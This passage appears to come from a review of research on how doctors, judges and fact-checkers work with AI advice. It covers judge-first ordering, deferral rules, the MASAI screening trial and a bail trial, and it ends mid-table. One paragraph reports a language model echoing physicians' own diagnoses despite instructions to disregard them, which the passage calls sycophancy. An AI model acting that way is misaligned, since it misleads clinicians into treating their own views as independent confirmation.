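A common proposal is to make doctors record their own answer before they see the model's advice, so that they have to examine the evidence themselves. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode recommends this order in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build it into their software. Experiments that compare the two orders show that judging first can change how much influence the AI has, but they give little reason to expect more accurate final answers.

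Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a first answer. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag next to those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the predictions from the start reported 20% of the findings the AI scored just below 60% and 48% of those it scored just above. For those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a large jump, so the flag itself seems to have swayed the radiologists, especially those who saw it from the start.

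Those who judged first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones that conflicted with the AI. That protected them from bad advice but also cost them good advice. On the findings that radiologists normally agree about, the results were:

| | Advice from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

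If these differences are real, judging first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all the findings. With only 19 participants, the differences are uncertain, so the one-third threshold is at most a rough guide. Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

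The results were similar for physicians working with a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 American physicians to diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Both groups did better than the 75% that the judge-first group had scored before seeing any advice. The AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

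The trial changed the AI's input as well as the order, because physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues later checked 58 of the cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when they were in its input, and in 3% when they weren't. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers, but language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy.

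If an AI copies from the physician's list, its agreement with her is weak confirmation. The same is true of a model that has learned from a doctor's own test orders. Software can prevent the copying by sending the AI only the case and showing its analysis after the physician has recorded hers. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this kind before they buy a diagnostic tool. Everett and colleagues didn't test such a system, so their trial doesn't show whether judging first would work better with an AI that hadn't seen the physician's list.

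The proposal is mainly meant to protect patients when the AI fails, and Schlicker and colleagues tested directly whether it does. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate. It was actually right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

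The physicians' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall than those who saw it from the start, and in the last block they did worse (52% correct compared with 65%). Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they had been replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

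The 13-point gap in the last block is weak evidence because each group had only 24 people, the researchers had predicted the opposite, and in that block they had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. The finding that first answers held steady while final answers got worse is more informative. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked whether anything had changed.

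The veterinary radiologists stuck to their first answers too firmly, while the physicians listening to heart sounds gave theirs up too easily. Expertise may explain the difference, because people who doubt their first answer give it up more readily. The radiologists were doing their everyday work and had a median of nine years' experience. Nearly half of the physicians had no professional experience, and the physicians on average rated their own skill with a stethoscope as middling.

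Hospitals can also use doctors' recorded first answers to detect a failing AI, however confident the doctors are. Suppose doctors are right about 75% of the recordings. If the AI is 90% accurate and its errors are unrelated to theirs, they will disagree with it about 30% of the time. If it becomes always wrong, they will disagree whenever they are right, which is 75% of the time. One doctor hearing ten recordings could attribute that to a difficult morning, but a hospital that counted disagreements across all its doctors would soon see that something had changed. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. The count requires answers that doctors gave before seeing the advice. Recording these seems to take little extra time. It made no detectable difference to how long the veterinary radiologists took, and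 in Everett and colleagues' trial it added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes.

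## Deciding which cases go to the human and which to the model

Doctors often misjudge how much weight to give a model's advice. A hospital can partly avoid the problem by letting the model decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a doctor, which computer scientists call *deferral*. A deferral rule has to predict whether the doctor or the model will do better on each case.

### When a case is worth a person's time

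A case should go to the human if

expected loss if the human decides + cost of the human's time < expected loss if the model decides.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000. The model has a 10% chance of being wrong about a patient, so its expected loss is £100. A doctor has a 4% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of £40, and her time costs £30. The total is £70, so the patient should go to her. If the model's chance of error were 6%, its expected loss would be £60 and the model should decide, even though the doctor would still be more accurate.

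The doctor hasn't seen the patient yet, so the rule can't use her private information directly. It has to rely on how often she was right about past patients with similar records. If private information helped her with those patients, her success rate already reflects it.

The simplest rules, which researchers have studied since 1970, use only the model's confidence and send people the cases where it is lowest. That works if the human is equally accurate on every case, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred scans and 100 sharp ones, and its radiologist has time to read 100. The model reads 70 of the blurred scans and 90 of the sharp ones correctly, while the radiologist would read 60 and 98 correctly. If she takes the blurred scans, where the model is less confident, the total is 60 + 90 = 150 correct, fewer than the model's 160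 alone. If she takes the sharp ones, the total is 70 + 98 = 168.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) estimated the errors of doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for damage from diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, but its error rate on a small group of others was far above its average.

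Part of the gain came from second opinions. If a clinic has 100 photographs and its doctors can do 100 readings, giving 60 photographs to the algorithm means two or three doctors can read each of the other 40. So the result doesn't show that a single doctor would beat the algorithm on those 40. Even someone who counts a machine's mistake as ten times worse than a doctor's has little reason to keep doctors on photographs that the algorithm always gets right, provided the clinic can identify those photographs in advance.

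### Learning the rule from past cases

One way to build a deferral rule is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and give each case to the human or the first model, whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain how this can waste the model's abilities. Suppose a simple model can learn the signs of an illness in adults or in children, but not both. Most patients are adults, so ordinary training will make it concentrate on them. If the doctor is already excellent with adults, the model would be more useful learning about children and leaving the adults to her.

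Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among the answers, and training tries to minimise the total, over past cases, of

−log(share given to the right answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share given to "defer").

Training thus rewards the model for favouring the right answer, and also for favouring "defer" when the human was right. For example, if 70% of patients with a certain record are ill and the doctor diagnoses 80% of them all correctly, then with enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares approach the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, or 39% for "ill", 17% for "healthy" and 44% for "defer". The patient goes to the doctor because the doctor's 80% is higher than the model's 70%. An optional setting gives less weight to cases the human got right, so that training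 concentrates on the ones the human got wrong.

The method needs past cases that record both the human's decision and the outcome, but selective labels can leave too few cases with known outcomes. The researchers tried it on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulated. Later work, much of it cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), deals with several experts, missing human judgements, workload limits and conditions that change over time.

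### Measuring what people do with a prediction

Most deferral rules treat the human's accuracy on a case as fixed. But it can change when the human sees a prediction, or learns that the model has already taken the easy cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that allows for both, which they revised in August 2026. It uses a quantity they write as V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated prediction of x:

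1. Calibrate the model's probabilities.
2. Show people its predictions for many cases, and record how often they are right at each value of x.
3. Compare V(x) with the larger of x and 1 − x, which is how often the model's own best guess is right.
4. Let the model decide wherever its best guess is right more often than people are, and send the other cases to people.
5. Use V(x) and the frequency of each prediction to estimate the accuracy of the whole arrangement, then test it on new people.

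Take 100 invented cases with a prediction of 95% and 100 with a prediction of 60%:

| Prediction | Right if the model decides | Right if people decide after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 88 |
| 60% | 60 | 68 |

The model alone is right 155 times, and people alone are right 156 times. If the model decides the first group of cases and people decide the second, together they are right 163 times.

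Someone who used the model's predictions perfectly would never do worse than the model on average, because she could always copy its answer. Letting the model decide cases alone therefore improves accuracy only if people misuse its predictions, for example by overriding confident ones too often. It can save time even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

V(x) also helps a designer decide how much to tell people. Suppose the predictions for two cases are 40% and 60%. The designer could show those numbers or say "50%" for both. If the exact numbers do at least as well in every such comparison, there is no reason to hide them. Vague advice could be better if confident predictions make people stop trying, as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 field experiment with recruiters suggests.

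The method assumes that people's accuracy depends on the number they see and not on how the model arrived at it or how the designer words it. This probably isn't exactly true. For instance, when the human and the model rely on much of the same evidence, the cases that are easy for one will tend to be easy for the other.

### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and it had no internet access. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

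In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each after seeing the AI's prediction. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI when its prediction was below 33% or above 69%. When the prediction was 50%, and following it was no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, and tried them on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement.

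| Who decides | Accuracy estimated from V(x) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People, who always see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of three rough levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, who never see the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

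Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and people who always saw the prediction by 2.6. But once the AI had taken the statements it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Those predictions were all between 33% and 69%, so they contained little information.

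Leaving out the advice also saved time. People took about 45 seconds per statement when they judged everything with the AI's help. The average across all statements, including those the AI decided, fell to 20 seconds when the AI handled the cases it was confident about, and to 16 seconds when people also judged the rest without seeing its predictions. Part of the drop from 20 to 16 seconds was because the AI decided slightly more of the statements.

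A formula that combined the participants' probabilities with the AI's was 75.3% accurate, little better than dividing the cases between them. This may be because people added almost nothing when the AI was confident. In other tasks, a human might have strong evidence that the AI lacks about a few of the cases where it is confident, and a formula could use evidence that would be lost if those cases were left to the AI alone.

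The measured accuracies were all within 1.6 points of the estimates, which is good evidence that V(x) can predict how an arrangement will perform. The largest error was for people who never saw the prediction. They did better than estimated, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

The finding that advice adds almost nothing may not apply to experts. The participants were amateurs whose main fault was trusting their own judgement too much, whereas the radiologists who read X-rays with CheXpert gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A hospital would have to measure V(x) for its own doctors.

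People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access, which was right about 86.4% of the statements. The best rule would still send 13.9% of them to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every case with the AI's advice would lower it to 83.0%. The researchers assumed that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. Errors in the answer key also affect the estimates. When the researchers checked 20 statements that Sol had supposedly got wrong, 12 had incorrect or ambiguous labels.

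### Why the largest disagreement may not need a person

Cases should go to a person when she is more likely than the model to be right, even if the two seldom disagree. Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about 30 of 100 scans of one kind, and the model is right in 25 of those disagreements and the radiologist in five. They disagree about only 10 of 100 scans of another kind, and the radiologist is right in nine and the model in one. Compared with letting the model decide, sending her the first group loses 20 correct answers, and sending her the second gains eight.

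*When Should Humans Step In?* examines a similar choice within a single case. An AI system has assessed every part of a long document, and a person has time to check only some of them. In its simplest version, the value of asking a person about one part is

(effect on the outcome of what the AI can't predict about the human's rating)² × (variance of what the AI can't predict).

Suppose reviewers rate the clarity of three research papers as 3, 5 and 7, while the model rates it as 6, 8 and 10. The gap is large but always the same, so subtracting three points from the model's ratings corrects them without asking a reviewer. For originality, the reviewers' ratings are 4, 6 and 8, and the model gives every paper a 6. The average gap is smaller, but only a reviewer can tell which paper deserves the 8. If originality also affects a paper's overall score, asking reviewers about originality is more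 useful than asking them about clarity.

The researchers tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects and predicted the paper's average score from the AI's ratings and a few of the human ones. With human ratings for the three aspects the rule chose, the average error was at most 0.013 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than with all ten human ratings. With only two human ratings, choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than using the rule.

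The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance, so a fixed checklist would have worked just as well here. The test was also easier than real use, because a language model had extracted the human ratings from the same reviews that supplied the final scores. When the ratings came from one reviewer and the scores from the others, three aspects still provided about 89% to 95% of the improvement gained from using all ten.

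A rule like this can miss rare but important problems. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never chose that aspect. The researchers recommend that a person always check such aspects, regardless of the rule's result.

### Sorting donated kidneys

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. The organisations that allocate kidneys normally offer each one to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order, but this passes over patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends when to offer a kidney out of order.

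The system estimates p, the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a kidney in the normal order when nobody accepts it in time, and a penalty of 0.5 to moving one out of that order unnecessarily. With these penalties, a kidney should move if p is below 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

The recommendations come from two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a larger model. Each rule comes with a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of the kidneys it covers. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. For example, an interval of 3% to 7% is enough to move a kidney, but an interval of 49% to 71% contains 2/3, so it leads to no recommendation. The system defers if neither model recommends an action or if they recommend opposite actions.

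On 21,574 kidneys set aside for testing, the system made 93.5% of the decisions and deferred the rest. Its average cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a more complex model that people can't easily interpret. The researchers had no human decisions for the deferred kidneys and used XGBoost's instead, so the study doesn't show how well the system would work with people.

It is also unclear whether the system deferred the right kidneys. The two interpretable models agreed on 79.4% of the test kidneys, and on those the system's cost was only 4.8% higher than XGBoost's. For another 14.2%, only one model made a recommendation. The system followed it, and these kidneys accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost. Even XGBoost did worse on them than on the deferred ones. Deferring them too would have sent about 21% of all kidneys to people.

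The confidence intervals measure how precisely the system has estimated a group's acceptance rate, not how predictable one kidney is or whether a person would do better. If a group has a very narrow interval around 60%, the system will move every kidney in the group, although patients would have accepted most of them in the normal order. Moving them all is the better policy if nobody knows more about the individual kidneys, but a surgeon with private information might be able to tell which ones would be accepted.

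Readable rules make it possible to check the system's reasoning. The researchers asked an AI agent to compare 113 rules with medical research, and it recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned acutely injured kidneys, which transplant centres have often refused although recent studies suggest that many work well. A model trained on past refusals will learn to predict more of them. Physicians have not yet confirmed the agent's conclusions.

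The system would have moved 70% of the better-quality kidneys that nobody used. Some of those might have reached a patient, but predicting that a kidney will be hard to place doesn't show that moving it would have led to a transplant. The data also left out donors whose kidneys had moved out of order, so the system wasn't trained on the cases that organisations judged hardest to place.

### One radiologist or two

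The evidence from breast cancer screening is much stronger, because a large randomised trial has tested a rule for dividing the work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

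*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That means 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% in the trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that a screening method is better, since it may still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the final results in the *Lancet*:

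| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met that standard because the upper limit was below 1.20. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the difference could be due to chance.

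The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but its value to patients is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, this implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is about 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have caught many of the other extra cancers in time, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't show how many belong to each group.

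The result is still impressive for a method that needs little more than half the readings. But *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) points out that MASAI compared two ways of organising the work. The trial didn't measure the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity. It also can't separate the benefit of dividing the mammograms from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

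### The case for separate roles

In a 2025 editorial, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three ways to do this. The AI can go first, for example by summarizing the patient's history for the radiologist. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital can divide the cases, with the AI handling some, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

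Their main reason is that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. Recent studies had also failed to show the expected benefits of combining radiologists with AI. The fact-checking experiment supports dividing cases between people and AI, since people did best when they didn't have to judge the AI's confident predictions. It offers no evidence about the other two arrangements.

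Rajpurkar and Topol give the example of an AI that clears normal scans without a radiologist. MASAI supports a milder version, because a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial and saw the AI's marks. There is some evidence that AI could clear normal mammograms without a radiologist. In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

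### Lost skills, harder caseloads and changing data

A radiologist who stops reading routine scans may gradually lose the skill she needs for the difficult ones still sent to her. Heydari describes an experiment in which students did better while using GPT-4 but worse than a control group once they lost access to it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the problem. This suggests that the loss depends on how people use the AI, though findings about students learning a subject may not apply to experts maintaining a skill. The effect of arrangements like MASAI's on radiologists' skills is still unknown.

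An AI system can look more valuable when people's skills decline. In Heydari's example, the score of people working with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their unaided score falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, although the service has become worse. A hospital has to track the results as well as the gap between assisted and unaided work to detect this.

Deferral also changes which cases people see. In the invented example with predictions of 95% and 60%, people who receive only the 60% group are right 68% of the time, while the model is right on about 95% of the cases it keeps. A manager comparing those figures might replace the people, although the model would be right only 60% of the time on their cases. Difficult cases may also be more tiring. The fact-checkers were about as accurate on them as V(x) predicted, but they judged only eight statements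 at a time under each arrangement, which is very different from a full working week.

Conversely, whoever reads the easy cases may become less watchful because they see so few cancers. Suppose 1,000 women have six cancers among them, and five of those are in the 100 mammograms with the highest scores. The radiologist who reads the other 900 will see only one cancer.

Finally, a rule that works today can fail when the patients, the scanner or the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one. Of the cancers found at screening, the older version gave 87.1% the highest score and the newer one 93.5%. That seems to be an improvement, but an update can also change which women get a second reader while the written rule stays the same. The kidney system has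 a similar weakness. One of its rules applies only to kidneys recovered by 2019, so it can never apply to a new one. The test kidneys also came from the same years as the training data.

Automation makes such changes harder to notice, because nobody else judges the cases the model decides. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends giving a random sample of cases a full human review. If a model decides 10,000 cases a month and is normally 95% accurate, reviewers should find about ten errors in a random sample of 200. If its accuracy falls to 85%, they should find about 30. The sample needs outcomes as well as human opinions, so if the model decides which patients to test, the hospital also has to test some of the patients it would leave untested.

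## Testing the human and the model together

A hospital can give doctors a model's advice, combine the doctors' judgements with the model's predictions by formula, or divide the cases between the doctors and the model. Whichever it chooses, it has to test the doctors and the model working together, because their separate accuracy doesn't show how well they will do in combination.

### Three scores to compare

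A full test measures people alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same kind of case. Many studies leave out the model alone and report only that people did better with its help (augmentation). People can improve in this way without knowing anything about when the model is right. Suppose doctors are right for 70% of patients and a model is right for 90%. A doctor who tosses a coin for each patient and copies the model on heads will be right for about 80%, which is ten points better than without the model but still worse than the model alone.

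Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is worth measuring where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. For example, a court that must leave bail decisions to a judge needs to know whether judges do better with a risk score than without one. Comparing the judges' accuracy with the model's own still shows how much of the model's information the judges leave unused.

The largest possible gain is also worth working out before paying for a trial. Shi and colleagues show that choosing between the human's answer and the model's can beat the more accurate of the two by at most the share of cases that only the less accurate one gets right. In the invented set of 100 cases from the start, only the human was right in 10% and only the model in 15%, so the limit was ten percentage points. The limit doesn't cover a doctor who sees the model's reasoning and reaches an answer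 that neither would have reached alone.

### A randomised trial with a bail judge

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) made the three-way comparison in a real court. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person gets a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or must deposit cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. It rates the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

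The analysis covers 1,891 cases, and its main outcome is a new crime. It counts two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because of selective labels. But the trial provided the score in randomly chosen cases, so both halves should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If a smaller share of people in one half get a signature bond and commit no crime, a larger share of that half must have got cash bail they didn't need. The researchers can therefore estimate how much the score changed the number of mistakes, even though the total stays unknown.

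In an invented example, each half of the trial has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge gives 750 people signature bonds, and 180 of them commit a crime while 570 don't. With the score, the judge gives 730 people signature bonds, and 165 commit a crime while 565 don't. There are 15 fewer missed crimes and 5 more cases of unnecessary cash bail, so the judge makes ten fewer mistakes. But if unnecessary cash bail is considered three times as bad as a missed crime, the two changes cancel out. A trial's designers should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors before they see the results.

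In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to total errors, missed crimes or unnecessary cash bail. One reason is that it changed few decisions. The judge's ruling matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% when the judge had. If the score never moved the judge away from its recommendation, it changed about one ruling in 18, which limits how much it could help or harm.

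### Scoring the model without letting it decide

No court let the PSA decide alone, but its recommendation exists for every case. These are the cases in which the judge did not see it:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives signature bond** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge gives cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the PSA agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the 195 cases where the judge was more lenient than the PSA, the person got a signature bond, and what they did next shows which was right. Only the 89 cases where the judge was stricter have missing outcomes.

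Suppose a quarter of the 195 committed a new crime, the same rate as in the data as a whole. Following the PSA would have avoided about 49 missed crimes but imposed unnecessary cash bail on the other 146 people. It would also have given signature bonds to the 89. Even if none of the 89 had then committed a new crime, unnecessary cash bail would have risen by 146 − 89 = 57 cases, so the rise is at least that large. The change in missed crimes could be anything from 49 fewer, if none of the 89 committed a new crime, to 40 more, if all of them did.

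Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by also using the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. They accounted for chance variation and found the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in missed crimes. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

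The judge was significantly better than the PSA if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower ratios the data don't show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The fuller 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues gives a threshold of 0.35 when only violent crimes count. So even someone who thinks a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail should prefer the judge. Many people would say a violent crime is much worse than that, and for them the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA is better.

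The same method can score any rule that produces an answer for each case. The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models or models trained on the county's own cases.

They also looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning for violence, and this reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

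These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that a single judge held all the hearings. The definition of a correct decision is also limited, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway.

### Why other studies favour the algorithm

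Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime substantially without jailing more people, and Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. These findings do not contradict the Dane County results, because the studies compared different things.

The most important difference is the threshold. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A score can rank people better than a judge and still give worse recommendations. Take 100 invented defendants, 25 of whom would commit a crime:

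| | Cash bail | Would have committed a crime | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed crimes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Score, same number as the judge | 25 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Score, at its own threshold | 40 | 16 | 24 | 9 | 33 |

James Greiner, one of the trial's leaders, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly, and the researchers argued that recalibrating it could fix this. That is plausible, but the trial didn't show that a recalibrated PSA would do better than the judge. Researchers could check this with the trial's existing data, because the method needs only a new set of recommendations.

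The studies also used different algorithms and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model from a large set of local cases, while the PSA is a short points-based score. The one judge in the Dane County study may be better than most, like the few in Angelova and colleagues' study who beat the algorithm.

A model that would make better decisions than a judge won't improve the judge's decisions if the judge ignores it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate the question of whether a model decides better than a judge from the question of whether it improves the judge's decisions. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm whose recommendations they could see, which is consistent with the finding that advice made little difference in Dane County. In a 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicted more accurately with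 an algorithm's advice than without it, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 three-way comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023. It is now mainly a record of how people worked with an earlier generation of AI. The average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations against the better side (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) hides large differences:

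| Kind of comparison | Combination compared with the better side |
|---|---|
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task.

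The results by skill are more informative about judgement. The doctor who copies the model on a coin toss always scores between the doctor's own score and the model's, so when the AI is better, the combination could fall short of it because people follow it more or less at random. Random copying can't explain why combinations gained when people were better, which supports the idea that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust themselves. A better AI also moves more tasks into the group where combinations did worst.

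Explanations and confidence ratings made no detectable difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most participants had no chance to learn how to use them. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and that only ten papers included feedback on which answers were right.

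With feedback, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12. Without feedback, they fell short of it by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, and the combination was 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. Explanations may help people only if they can find out afterwards whether the explanations were good.

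This idea is promising but has weak support. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than in practice. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, and a judge can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

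Feedback during a test can also make people look better than they would be at work. The online workers who matched COMPAS were told after each prediction whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate in later studies that withheld this information. A test of human judgement should therefore give people only the feedback they would get on the job.

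### When people get used to a model

Learning also complicates trials. A doctor may trust a model too little in the first week and too much in the tenth, or begin to ignore its alerts. She may also get better or worse at working without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

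They propose a trial in which some doctors always have the model, some never do, some start using it partway through and some stop. Here is a small invented version that lasts three months:

| Group of doctors | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Correct in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
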